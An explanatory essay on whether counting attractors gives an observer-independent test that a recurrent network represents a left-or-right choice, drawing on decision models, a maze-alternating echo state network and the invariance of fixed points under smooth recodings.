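# Counting attractors as an observer-independent test that a recurrent network represents a binary choice

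## What do attractors have to do with a left-or-right decision?

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units that feed their activity back to one another, so the network's next state depends on its present state as well as its input. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of brain circuits, and machine-learning researchers train them on tasks that unfold over time. One of the simplest of these is a binary choice, in which the network receives evidence and its output then goes left or right.

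An analyst who records a network's units can often sort their activity into "left" and "right" patterns, but this division may come from the analyst rather than from the network's own dynamics. One proposed test is to count attractors, which are roughly the patterns of activity into which the network settles. If the network has two stable states with an unstable state between them, that structure stays the same under every smooth, reversible change in how someone describes the activity, so the count would not depend on who describes it.

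### A network as a moving point

Write down the activity of all N units at one instant. The result is a list of N numbers, which is a point in an N-dimensional space, the state space. As the activity changes, the point moves, and the network's equations fix its direction and speed at every location. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, used a typical rule of this kind for networks of 256 units. Without its noise term it reads

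τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b)

Here h is the state and u is the input. The term −h pulls each unit back towards zero, W_rec h sums the signals between units, W_in u adds the input, and b is a constant. The function σ makes each unit's response to the total it receives nonlinear, and τ sets how quickly the state changes. A separate equation called the readout, z = W_out h + b_out, turns the state into an output but does not affect how the state changes.

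Now hold the input constant. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so that dh/dt = 0. The network may or may not come to rest there in practice, because that depends on what happens to states close by. To find out, one replaces the rule near the fixed point with its best linear approximation, the Jacobian matrix, whose entries give the effect of a small change in one unit on the rate of change of another. An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction along which a small displacement grows or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the rate: the displacement changes in proportion to e^(λt). (Complex eigenvalues add a rotation, and only their real part matters for growth.)

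If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all small displacements die out and the fixed point is a sink. If some real parts are negative and others positive, the fixed point is a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. *Attractor-state itinerancy in neural circuits with synaptic depression* classifies saddles by the number of eigenvalues with positive real part. The simplest picture of a binary choice has a saddle with exactly one such eigenvalue. Many artificial networks move in discrete steps instead of continuously. In these networks, a displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude, |λ|, is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, as *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* sets out.

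A sink is the simplest attractor. The review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. An attractor can also be a cycle or something more complicated. Two sinks taken together also draw in all the states near them, but the pair doesn't count as a third attractor because it isn't minimal.

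An attractor's basin is the set of all starting states that end up at the attractor. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as the states whose distance from the attractor goes to zero as the number of steps grows without limit. A basin boundary separates one basin from another. In the simplest case, it consists of the states that flow into a saddle, called the saddle's stable manifold.

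### An example with two variables

All of these objects appear in a system small enough to solve by hand:

dx/dt = x − x³ + u
dy/dt = −y

When the input u is zero, fixed points require y = 0 and x − x³ = 0, so there are three, at x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. The two variables do not influence each other, so the eigenvalues are the slopes of the two right-hand sides, 1 − 3x² and −1. At both x = 1 and x = −1, the eigenvalues are −2 and −1, so these points are sinks. At the origin they are +1 and −1, so it is a saddle. We let the sink at x = 1 stand for "right" and the sink at x = −1 for "left".

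If one copy of the system starts at (0.01, 1) and another at (−0.01, 1), they travel almost together at first, because y shrinks quickly while x is still tiny. After 3 units of time, y has fallen to 0.05 and the two values of x are 0.20 and −0.20. After 5 units they are 0.83 and −0.83. After 7, each copy is within half a percent of its sink, and the gap between them has grown from 0.02 to about 2. Differences within a basin shrink instead. A copy that starts at (3, −2) ends at the same sink as the one that started at (0.01, 1).

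Only the sign of the starting x decides the outcome, so the basin boundary is the line x = 0. A state exactly on that line moves to the origin and stays there until something nudges it. A state very near the line still reaches a sink, but takes about 2.3 time units longer for every tenfold decrease in its starting distance from the line.

The system moves straight downhill on a landscape of height −x²/2 + x⁴/4 + y²/2, which has a hollow at each sink and a pass between them at the saddle. A ball placed near the pass rolls into one hollow or the other.

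### Two groups of neurons in competition

*Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (Wang, 2002) introduced the classic decision model with this structure. The model simulates an experiment in which a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, judges whether the dots that move together are drifting left or right, and answers with an eye movement. The difficulty depends on the percentage of dots that move together, called the coherence. The model has two groups of excitatory neurons, one for each direction. Neurons within a group strongly excite one another, and both groups excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons that suppresses them.

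If the left group starts to fire slightly faster than the right, it excites itself more and also drives the shared inhibition harder, which suppresses the right group. The right group then excites itself less and falls further behind, until one group fires at about 20 spikes per second and the other at about 3. Which group wins can be a matter of chance. Wang ran 1,000 trials at zero coherence, with equal average input to both sides, and each group won about half of them. The two outcomes stayed equally likely when Wang removed all fluctuation from the stimulus, because background noise inside the network was enough to decide the winner. But when Wang weakened the recurrent excitation until the network could no longer sustain its attractors, the activity of the two groups no longer separated at low coherence, and there was no categorical choice.

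A model of thousands of spiking neurons is hard to analyse, so Wong and Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, reduced it. They first replaced each population by its average, which took 2,000 neurons down to 11 variables. Then they held the neurons that favour neither direction at a constant rate, approximated the response of the inhibitory cells by a straight line, and assumed that everything faster than the slowest synaptic current (which decays over 100 milliseconds) is always at its equilibrium. Two variables survive, S₁ and S₂, the levels of slow excitation in the two groups:

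dS₁/dt = −S₁/τ + (1 − S₁) γ r₁
dS₂/dt = −S₂/τ + (1 − S₂) γ r₂

The firing rate r₁ rises with S₁ and falls with S₂, and r₂ does the reverse; γ is a constant. Although much simplified, the reduced model still comes close to the monkeys' accuracy and reaction times.

The model has two variables, so its state can be plotted in a plane. With an unbiased stimulus, Wong and Wang found one sink on each side of the diagonal S₁ = S₂ and a saddle on it. The saddle's stable manifold is the boundary between the two basins. On a typical trial, the state first drifts along the diagonal towards the saddle, with the two groups about equally active. Noise then pushes it to one side, and it moves to the sink there. The two copies in the small example followed the same route, with y shrinking first and x growing afterwards. If the state passes the saddle at a distance ε, the time it spends nearby grows with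 the logarithm of 1/ε. This slow passage helps a decision last many hundreds of milliseconds, although no component has a time constant above 100 milliseconds. It can also explain why errors take longer than correct answers, as they did in the monkeys. When the evidence favours one side, the state starts in the correct basin and has to cross the boundary to produce an error, which tends to bring it close to the saddle.

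Standage, Wang and Blohm (2014), in *Neural dynamics implement a flexible decision bound with a fixed firing rate*, describe the same model with a ball between two hollows. Wong and Wang had also used such a landscape, but warned that it is purely illustrative because their model needs both of its dimensions. For the small example, though, the landscape is exact. Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain*, still cite both decision papers for the mechanistic account of categorical choice.

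Roxin and Ledberg (2008), in *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, showed that competition models in general reduce to a cubic equation of this kind near the input strength at which the undecided state becomes unstable. At that point, activity decays quickly along every direction in state space but one. Let X be the position along the remaining direction, in which one group gains as the other loses. Swapping the two groups turns X into −X, so when their inputs are equal the equation can contain only odd powers of X, and the lowest are X and X³. A difference between the inputs adds a constant. If the coefficient of X is positive and that of X³ is negative, a change of units gives x − x³ + u, where u is the difference in evidence. The variable y stands in for the directions that decay.

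Roxin and Ledberg thought a positive cubic term was more likely for the brain area in the monkey experiments, whose neurons keep firing after the stimulus has gone. With a positive term, the choice states appear at a distance from the undecided state instead of branching off from it, and the equation needs a higher power of X to keep them stable. So the example is a fair model of one regime of competition but probably a poor model of that brain area.

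Trained networks can have the same arrangement. Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network with 15 variables on a two-choice task and found two sinks, with a saddle whose stable manifold separates their basins. The boundary has flat and curved pieces and lies at nearly equal distances from the two sinks, about 0.34 and 0.32. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed a 100-unit network that uses context to determine which of two sensory cues to base its choice on. With the sensory input on, the network has one sink for each choice and an unstable fixed point with a single positive eigenvalue. A one-variable polynomial equation of degree five was enough to reproduce its behaviour during the decision.

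### The argument and what it needs

Counting attractors is appealing partly because so much else about a network varies. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many networks trained on the same three tasks. The geometry of their activity varied considerably with the architecture and activation function, but the arrangement of their fixed points varied far less. The argument about observers rests on a mathematical regularity rather than this empirical one.

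An observer, in this context, is anyone who describes the network's state by a set of measured or computed coordinates. A smooth recoding is a differentiable change of coordinates with a differentiable inverse, and an invariant is a property that has the same value before and after every smooth recoding. The argument has no single author. Its parts come from dynamical systems theory and from decision models like those above, and in its strongest short form it runs as follows:

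Under a fixed input the network has exactly two attractors, both sinks, and the states that flow into a saddle form the boundary between their basins. The network goes left from one basin and right from the other. Every smooth recoding preserves the sinks, the saddle and the boundary, so the distinction between left and right comes from the network's dynamics rather than the observer's coordinates.

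In the system dx/dt = −x, every state goes to the same attractor at zero. An analyst can label positive values of x "right" and negative values "left", but nothing in the motion marks the boundary between them.

The argument needs five things.

1. **A recoding that loses nothing.** Observers must be able to translate their descriptions into one another in both directions. Someone who records only y in the small example sees every trial decay to zero, and counts one sink.

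2. **A stated input.** The fixed points of the small example solve x − x³ + u = 0, so a count of them refers to some particular value of u. Driscoll and colleagues accordingly treated each period of constant input as a separate system with its own fixed points. For brain circuits, which never stop receiving input, Khona and Fiete speak of "effectively autonomous" dynamics when the input is steady and does not favour some of the attractors over others.

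3. **No further attractors.** "Exactly two" is a claim about the whole state space, including regions that no trial has visited. Extra attractors are easy to come by: two units that do not interact, each with an "on" and an "off" state, already have four sinks between them.

4. **A readout that separates the basins.** Something has to connect each basin to one action. In the small example the sign of x does this and the sign of y does not. In the Wong–Wang model the choice goes to whichever group first reaches 15 spikes per second.

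5. **Enough time to settle.** A basin is defined by where a state ends up eventually, and a decision has a deadline. When Wang showed the model a stimulus of only 200 milliseconds, on many trials the network reached neither choice attractor and fell back to rest, and Wang had to assign those choices at random.

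## Why is decoding left and right from the activity not enough?

The usual way to look for a choice in a network is to decode it from the activity. An analyst records the activity, labels each state with the action that followed, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the state. If the classifier succeeds on new states, the activity contains information about the choice. Decoding is much easier than counting attractors because it doesn't require equations, constant input or a search of the state space.

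The best-known objection is that a network may contain information it never uses. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this can happen when information is left over from earlier processing. The more important problem here is that a network can contain and use the information without having separate left and right attractors.

### A bot that alternates

Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2022), in *From implicit learning to explicit representations*, simulated a bot in a maze shaped like a figure 8. The two loops share a central corridor, and the bot has to turn left at its end on one pass and right on the next. Someone who sees only the junction will say that the bot alternates. They asked whether the bot has an explicit rule to alternate or is just following a moderately complicated path.

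The bot moves at constant speed. At each step, eight sensors measure the distance to the walls, and a recurrent network converts the readings into the bot's next orientation. It is an echo state network, which means that its internal connections are random and stay as they are, while training adjusts only the output weights. This one has 1,400 units, and their activities x follow the rule

x[n] = (1 − α) x[n−1] + α tanh(W x[n−1] + W_in [1; u[n]])

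where u holds the sensor readings and the 1 supplies a constant. The leak rate α is 0.0181, so a unit moves less than 2% of the way to its new value at each step.

To produce training data, the researchers sent a simple wall-avoiding vehicle round the figure-eight maze, with extra walls at the junction to force it into the intended loop. They then removed those walls and collected the true sensor readings, which gave about 50,000 steps, or 71 complete circuits. After training, the network steered the bot round both loops without collisions and switched loops about every 350 steps, without any input indicating which way to turn.

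Chaix-Eichel and colleagues then tried to predict the next turn with two standard classifiers, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method, using 900 data points from the central corridor. Both had an accuracy of 1 when given the network's state, but scored 0.57 and 0.43 when given the sensor readings, which is about what guessing would give. The prediction switched just a few dozen steps after each turn, long before the bot returned to the corridor. They also plotted the activity along its first two principal components, the two directions in which it varied most. Over seven circuits, the activity formed two symmetrical lobes, one for each loop, which a straight line could separate.

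In a second experiment, Chaix-Eichel and colleagues gave a network two more inputs, one for each direction, and switched on the appropriate one when the bot was in the central corridor. This bot could follow arbitrary sequences, such as two loops on one side and then two on the other. The first bot could only alternate, and they describe it as "trapped inside an attractor". However, the two bots used separately trained networks, not one network with its cues on and off. The second network had a leak rate more than three times as high, and its cue inputs were scaled about ten times as strongly as its sensor inputs.

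### One attractor or two?

The study calls the two lobes "sub-attractors", but also describes a single attractor that the bot cannot escape. It includes no analysis of fixed points or cycles that would show how many attractors there are, so readers have to infer the number from the set-up.

Before looking for attractors, we have to decide what the system is. The network alone is incomplete, because its rule depends on the readings u, which change as the bot moves. These readings depend on the bot's position and orientation, which in turn depend on the network's earlier outputs. The full system therefore includes the network's 1,400 activities, the bot's two position coordinates and its orientation. Apart from noise, these 1,403 numbers determine their own next values. This combined system has no outside input, so we can look for its attractors directly.

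Suppose that the bot and its network settle into a regular double lap. The combined state then travels round a closed loop about once every 700 steps. If nearby states converge to this loop, it is one attractor. The left lobe is not an attractor in its own right, because every state in it moves on to the right lobe within about 350 steps, and the same is true in reverse. On this inference the alternation has a single attractor, and it is the observer who divides it into a left half and a right half. (The combined system could have further attractors, such as endless circling of one loop, but the two lobes would not be evidence of them.)

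A system with two variables shows the same thing:

dr/dt = r(1 − r²)
dφ/dt = 1

Here r is the distance from the origin and φ is the angle. Every state except the origin spirals towards the circle r = 1 and goes round it forever, so there is one attractor. If an analyst labels the two halves of the circle "left" and "right", a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. It can also separate "top" from "bottom", or the two sides of any other line through the centre, and the motion gives no reason to prefer one of these divisions.

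The maze has two loops regardless of who describes it, so "left" and "right" are not arbitrary labels for the bot's behaviour. They describe where the bot is on its circuit, but the combined dynamics do not settle into one or the other.

The network by itself might still have two attractors. We could test this by stopping the bot halfway along the corridor, holding its eight sensor readings constant, and running the network twice, once from a state it had before a left turn and once from a state it had before a right turn. If both runs end at the same attractor, the difference between them was only a fading trace of the loop the bot had just left. If they end at different attractors, the network can hold the choice on its own, and the changing readings elsewhere in the maze must switch it between them.

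Perfect decoding is compatible with both outcomes, and Chaix-Eichel and colleagues report no such test. Nor do the network's settings give the answer. A unit with no input at all would lose half its activity in about 38 steps, which is short compared with a loop of 350. But the recurrent connections are strong enough that they could keep a difference alive for much longer. (A network that always forgets its starting state has the echo state property, which the name "echo state network" does not guarantee.)

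Success with cues also does not establish how many attractors a network has. In the second experiment, the input differs between left and right turns, so a network with only one attractor under each cue could turn the correct way.

### Why the classifiers had to succeed

An accuracy of 1 is weak evidence that the network represents a binary choice, because it follows almost entirely from the bot's behaviour. Without noise, if the combined state were exactly the same at some point on a left-bound pass and on a right-bound pass, the same rule would produce the same future, and the bot would turn the same way both times. So any bot that alternates reliably must be in different states on the two passes. The sensor readings barely distinguish these states, so the difference must be mostly in the network, where a flexible enough classifier will find it.

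The network doesn't have to learn this difference. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2024) explains that even randomly connected recurrent networks store information about their recent inputs. A related mathematical result in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) is that a linear map can recover a broad class of an input's properties to any desired accuracy, given enough random features of that input. How far this applies to networks of practical size has to be tested. In an arithmetic test in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), classifiers could read some remainders perfectly from the raw digits and also from an untrained random network. The paper therefore recommends making both comparisons before treating decoding as evidence of learning.

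By that standard, the sensor comparison in the maze study is too weak. The classifiers received only the current sensor readings, whereas the network had also received all the earlier ones. A classifier given the last few hundred steps of readings would probably also succeed, since they include the loop that the bot has just left. Also, because the turns strictly alternate, the last turn determines the next, so a memory of the last turn would give the same result as a plan for the next.

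Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity with rats. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reviews research on splitter cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire differently on a shared stretch of maze depending on where the rat has come from or where it is going. In *Splitter cells inside a random but embodied computational model*, Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2024) applied the review's analysis to a random network in the 8-shaped maze and found splitter cells there too. They concluded that any model doing the task "will" show the same cell activity. The abstract of *On the epistemic role of hippocampal cells*, which describes the same work, uses "might", which seems safer because alternation guarantees a difference somewhere in the combined state, but not necessarily in single units.

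### Information that is present and information that is used

Several of the rat experiments also show a mismatch between the signal and the decision. Duvelle and colleagues describe one in which 41–44% of the relevant cells in the central corridor were splitters when rats alternated without a delay, although the rats did not need the hippocampus for this task. With a delay they did need it, yet the share in the corridor fell to between 4% and 15%, although splitters did appear during the delay itself. In another experiment, a cue late in the corridor sometimes told the rat which arm to choose. The rats chose correctly, but their splitter cells kept indicating the other arm until after the decision, so a decoder trained on those cells would have predicted the wrong turn.

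Other findings suggest that the splitter signal is linked to the rat's choices. The signal is often weaker on trials where the rat makes a mistake, and in one study the signal during a delay matched the wrong arm that the rat then took. Duvelle and colleagues see substantial evidence for a link with individual decisions, but it is correlational, because nobody can yet easily manipulate the splitter signal alone.

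In artificial networks, researchers can intervene directly on the activity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) replaced parts of the internal activity of image models that count objects. In the final layer, classifiers could read the count accurately from activity that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activity changed the answer even though classifiers recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise found that many of the features a classifier relied on did not drive the model's behaviour, though some influenced both the classifier and the behaviour.

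The maze bot is a better case for decoding than these. It turns in different directions on nearly the same sensor readings, so its turns must depend on some difference in the network's state. But the bot steers through its output weights, not through the classifier, and those weights may depend on a different feature of the activity from the one the classifier uses. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) makes a similar distinction between decoders used only for analysis and models of how later parts of the brain read a signal.

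Many analysts allow only linear decoders, but whether a straight line can separate two sets of states depends on the coordinates. Suppose "right" means x > 0 and "left" means x < 0, and a second observer uses X = x + y² and Y = y. This recoding is smooth and reversible, since x = X − Y² and y = Y. The boundary is a straight line for the first observer but the parabola X = Y² for the second. In the second observer's coordinates, the right-hand state originally at (0.1, 0) lies inside the triangle formed by the left-hand states originally at (−0.1, 0), (−0.1, 2) and (−0.1, −2), so no straight line can separate it from them.

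Allowing every possible decoder removes this dependence, but it also makes almost any distinction decodable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for causal abstraction, a method that maps a network's internal states to the variables of an algorithm and checks whether interventions on the two have matching effects. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. So interventions alone do not solve the problem if the analyst can choose any map.

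### Left and right without an observer

Nicolas Rougier, one of the researchers behind the maze study, has since made independence from the observer an explicit aim. *Embodied decision making and the emergence of concepts* is a PhD project he advertised in Bordeaux, to run from October 2025 to October 2028. A simulated agent is to learn to alternate in a T-shaped maze whatever its exact geometry, as long as the layout of connections stays the same. The echo state network will be small enough to analyse its dynamics thoroughly, and the project will examine the agent's behaviour and its sensory and motor states alongside its neural activity.

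The goal is to find the conditions under which concepts such as left and right emerge, and to prove that they exist independently of an external observer. Rougier names a "manifold-based approach" (a manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent within a larger space) but does not mention counting attractors, which is one possible way to pursue the goal.

A test that succeeds where decoding fails must be able to give a negative result even for a bot that alternates perfectly. It must therefore track where states go, not just whether an observer can tell them apart. With two sinks, "left" stays "left" while the input is constant, but on the closed loop it becomes "right" about 350 steps later without any push. The result must also stay the same when another observer changes the coordinates or trains a different classifier. Running the maze network with frozen sensors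 would be such a test, and the published evidence is consistent with either result.

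## Which observers must agree on the number of attractors?

Two observers must count the same number of attractors if a smooth recoding translates one's coordinates into the other's. The proof uses only a few properties of the recoding, and if the recoding lacks one of them, the observers can get different counts.

### Why a smooth recoding preserves the count

Hold the input constant and write the network's rule as dx/dt = F(x), where x stands for all N activities at once. A second observer describes the same state by z = f(x), where f is a smooth recoding. By the chain rule, this observer sees the velocity

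dz/dt = Df(x) F(x)

Df(x) is the matrix of first derivatives of f. It converts small displacements, and therefore velocities, from the old coordinates into the new ones. Because f has a differentiable inverse, Df(x) is invertible, so it maps only the zero vector to zero. The new velocity is therefore zero exactly where the old one is, so each fixed point has one counterpart and no others appear.

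Now displace the state slightly from a fixed point. The displacement δ changes at the rate Jδ, where J is the Jacobian matrix. In the new coordinates the displacement is Df δ, so the new Jacobian is

J′ = Df J Df⁻¹

with Df taken at the fixed point. If Jv = λv, then J′(Df v) = Df Jv = λ(Df v), which means that every eigenvalue carries over unchanged. A sink stays a sink, and a saddle keeps its number of repelling directions. Prasad (2015), in *A Note On Topological Conjugacy For Perpetual Points*, derives both results, but states the one about eigenvalues only for linear recodings. It holds for nonlinear ones too, because their extra term contains the velocity as a factor and so vanishes at a fixed point.

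For a recoding to preserve basins of attraction, it and its inverse only need to be continuous, meaning that they keep nearby states together. If a state converges to a sink, its recoded version converges to the recoded sink, and the inverse gives the converse. The recoding therefore maps each basin onto a basin and the boundary between basins onto the corresponding boundary. The same argument applies to cycles and more complicated attractors.

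For a network that moves in steps, the second observer's rule translates z back into x, applies the network's rule once, and translates the result into z. Fixed points and eigenvalues agree here too. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) uses this relation to define when two systems perform the same computation. Some relabelling of states must turn one system's rule into the other's.

### What the observers can still disagree about

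Take the small example again, dx/dt = x − x³ and dy/dt = −y, and let the second observer use X = e^x and Y = y + x². This is a smooth recoding of the plane onto the half-plane X > 0, with inverse x = ln X and y = Y − (ln X)². The rule becomes

dX/dt = X(ln X − (ln X)³)
dY/dt = −Y + 3(ln X)² − 2(ln X)⁴

The system looks quite different in the new coordinates, but it still has three fixed points, now at (0.37, 1), (1, 0) and (2.72, 1). The eigenvalues are still −2 and −1 at the outer two points, and +1 and −1 at the middle one. The basin boundary, which was the line x = 0, is now the line X = 1.

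The distances have changed, however. Along the first coordinate, each sink was 1 unit from the boundary. In the new coordinates, the right-hand sink is 1.72 units away and the left-hand one is 0.63. If we measured how secure a choice is by its sink's distance from the boundary, the two choices would be equally secure for one observer and very unequally secure for the other. Likewise, the nearly equal distances that Eisenmann and colleagues found in their 15-variable network hold only in the coordinates they used.

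Angles also change. At the right-hand sink, the two directions along which displacements shrink without turning are perpendicular in (x, y) but meet at about 54° in (X, Y). The landscape's height still falls along every path, but the state no longer moves straight downhill.

Basin volumes also depend on the coordinates. In the original coordinates each basin is half the plane, but in the new ones the left basin is a strip of width 1 and the right basin is everything beyond it. If we choose starting states evenly between X = 0 and X = 3, a third of them go left. If we choose them evenly between x = −1.5 and x = 1.5, half of them do. The statement "half of all starting states go left" is therefore incomplete unless we specify how we choose the states. A recoding can even change the number of peaks in a probability density of the activity, because it stretches some regions and compresses others.

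Slow points matter most to anyone who counts fixed points by computer. The system dx/dt = x² + 0.01 has no fixed point, but the state slows to a speed of 0.01 as it passes x = 0. A second observer who records z = 10 arctan(10x), a smooth recoding of the line onto the interval from −15.7 to 15.7, finds that dz/dt = 1, so the state moves at constant speed and there is no slow point. Both observers agree that the state takes about 31 time units to cross from far left to far right, but the first sees it spend half of that time between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1.

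This is an instance of a general theorem. Tan, Walker and colleagues explain in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) that, near any state that is not a fixed point, some smooth recoding turns the motion into uniform motion in a straight line. Analysts commonly search for fixed points by minimising q, half the squared length of the network's next step (*The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, 2026). All observers agree on where q is zero but may disagree on where it is small, so an analyst who accepts every state with q below some threshold is no longer counting an invariant.

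### Continuous recodings and different clocks

Some translations between observers are continuous in both directions but not differentiable in both. These observers still agree on the attractors and their basins, because the argument about basins used only continuity, but they can disagree on the eigenvalues. For example, if z = x³, then dx/dt = −x becomes dz/dt = −3z. Both descriptions have one sink, but its eigenvalue is −1 in x and −3 in z.

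Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, distinguish continuous from smooth recodings of linear systems. If no eigenvalue has a real part of zero, a continuous recoding between two systems exists whenever both have the same number of attracting directions and the same number of repelling ones. A smooth recoding exists only if their Jacobians satisfy J′ = HJH⁻¹ for some invertible matrix H. A continuous recoding can therefore make states spiral into a sink that they previously approached directly.

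The cube also shows how a recoding can produce a false fixed point. The system dx/dt = 1 has no fixed point, because the state moves at constant speed. With z = x³, the velocity becomes 3x², or 3z^(2/3), which is zero at z = 0. The state still passes through z = 0, because if x = t then z = t³. The false fixed point appears because the derivative of x³ is zero at x = 0, so the inverse, the cube root, is not differentiable there. Prasad warns that such points can create fixed points that the original system does not have. The new equation also fails to determine what happens after the state reaches z = 0, since a state that stays there forever satisfies it too. Tan and colleagues make the same point with dx/dt = √|x|, whose solutions can either stay at zero or leave it. An observer can detect the error by watching the state cross z = 0, but not by searching for zero velocity.

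Observers may also use different clocks. If one clock runs faster in some states than in others, the velocity at each state x is multiplied by a positive factor c(x). The fixed points stay where they are, and all the eigenvalues at a given fixed point are multiplied by the same positive factor, so sinks and saddles keep their types. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes topological conjugacy, in which the two descriptions share the same time, from topological equivalence, in which they need not. Chen and colleagues use a smooth version of equivalence that preserves the number and type of fixed points and cycles but not the periods of the cycles. This is a serious omission for a decision with a deadline, because observers with different clocks agree that there are two sinks but can disagree about whether the network reaches one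 in time.

### Observers who record too little

It would be too strong to say that every smooth observer counts the same number of attractors. Suppose that someone records only z = x² in the small example. Then

dz/dt = 2x(x − x³) = 2z(1 − z)

This system has one sink, at z = 1, and an unstable fixed point at z = 0. The function z = x² is smooth but not invertible, and it maps the sinks at x = 1 and x = −1 to the same value. An observer who records only z can't tell that a sink is missing, because x and −x move as mirror images and z alone is enough to predict the future of z.

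The loss is easier to notice without that symmetry. Prasad applies the same squaring to dx/dt = x² − A², in which x and −x have the same velocity. Their squares then move in opposite directions, so the observer sees the same z sometimes rise and sometimes fall. A small bias also helps. Setting u = 0.1 in the small example moves the sinks to about 1.05 and −0.95, with squares of about 1.10 and 0.89. According to *Identification and Control of Symmetric Systems*, the symmetries of real physical systems are almost never exact, so perfect merging should be rare. But noise can easily hide a small gap between the squares.

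Partial recording can merge two sinks, but it cannot split one. All trajectories that approach the same sink produce recordings that approach the same value, provided that the measurement is continuous. If a recorded neuron settles at two different values under the same constant input, the network has at least two fixed points, however many other neurons nobody recorded. (They might still be two points on a line attractor, a continuous line of states that the network can hold, and the activity must really have settled.)

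Casdagli, Sauer and Yorke (1991) proved that almost every choice of n measurements gives different readings for different states in a set, as long as n is more than twice the set's box-counting dimension. This dimension is 0 for a finite set of points and 1 for an ordinary curve. One measurement is therefore almost always enough for an observer to tell two sinks apart, and three are almost always enough to distinguish the states on the curve that runs from one sink through the saddle to the other. But a one-to-one continuous description of a whole region of an N-dimensional state space takes at least N measurements. Measurements of a few neurons can therefore support the claim that there are at least two attractors, but not that there are exactly two.

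"Almost every" also allows exceptions, such as y in the small example, and experimenters do not choose their measurements at random from all possible ones. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, by Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, shows that when one recurrent network imitates the activity of another, partial observation can give the imitator a different mechanism, even when its input is known.

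An analyst who keeps only the first few principal components also records too little. These components may not separate the sinks, and they depend on the units of measurement. Suppose that in some recordings of the small example, x has a variance of 1, y has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component is then x, which separates the sinks. If another observer records 100y instead of y, that variable has a variance of 100 and becomes the first component. Both sinks lie at zero along it, so a plot of this component alone shows one resting state instead of two.

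### Using the past to fill in what is missing

An observer who measures too few variables can add earlier values of those variables. This method, called delay embedding, replaces a single recorded value s(t) with the list s(t), s(t − τ), s(t − 2τ) and so on, where τ is a fixed delay.

Earlier measurements help identify the hidden variables because each variable affects them differently. Suppose someone records only s = x + y near the sink at x = 1. A single value of s cannot separate a displacement in x from a displacement in y. But after one unit of time, the displacement in x has shrunk to about 14% of its original size and the displacement in y to 37%, so a second value of s gives a second equation, and the two equations have a single solution. If both displacements shrank at the same rate, the second equation would only repeat the first.

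Takens' theorem makes this idea general. *Embedding of Low-Dimensional Sensory Dynamics in Recurrent Networks* (O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella, 2026) states it for a system whose states form a compact m-dimensional manifold, a smooth and bounded space without edges. The rule for one time step must be smooth and invertible, and it must have finitely many periodic orbits (including fixed points), each with distinct eigenvalues. Then 2m + 1 successive values of a generic measurement give an embedding, a smooth one-to-one copy of the original states with a smooth inverse. The invariance proof applies to this copy, so its attractors match those of the original.

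The word "generic" means that the theorem holds for most smooth measurements in a technical sense. *Wasserstein Geometry of Information Loss in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) stresses that this does not guarantee that a particular measurement will work. It also does not imply that most weighted sums of activities will work. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) gives an example in the plane for which no linear measurement makes the delay description one-to-one.

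The activity at a sink does not change, so all the delayed values at that sink are equal. If the measurement has the same value at both sinks, their delay lists are identical, however many delays the observer adds. Both y and x² fail in this way.

*Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (2018) shows the effect of symmetry in the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. Its equations stay the same if x and y both change sign and z does not. The study trained a reservoir computer, a fixed dynamical system with trained outputs, to reproduce all three variables from one. The error was 0.00065 with x as the input and 0.62 with z.

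Even with a suitable measurement, the data must include trials that end at each sink. *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (2026) points out that a continuous recording typically captures only one invariant subset of the states, so even a long recording of a network at its left-hand sink gives no information about the right-hand one. In theory almost any delay τ will do, but with noise and limited precision the choice matters. Tan and colleagues show with a noisy sine wave that a delay that is too short makes different phases hard to tell apart, while a quarter of a period separates them well.

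The theorem also assumes a rule that does not change from one step to the next. If the input varies, the observer may reconstruct its source. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella study networks that forget their starting state and settle into a fixed correspondence with the environment. If the environment's state has d dimensions, more than 2d units are generically enough for each environmental state to correspond to a distinct network state. Such a network has only one attractor under constant input, yet its activity can copy a ring or a more complicated shape from the environment. For the maze bot, a delay embedding made while it drives would describe the bot and the maze together.

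### Coordinates that change over time

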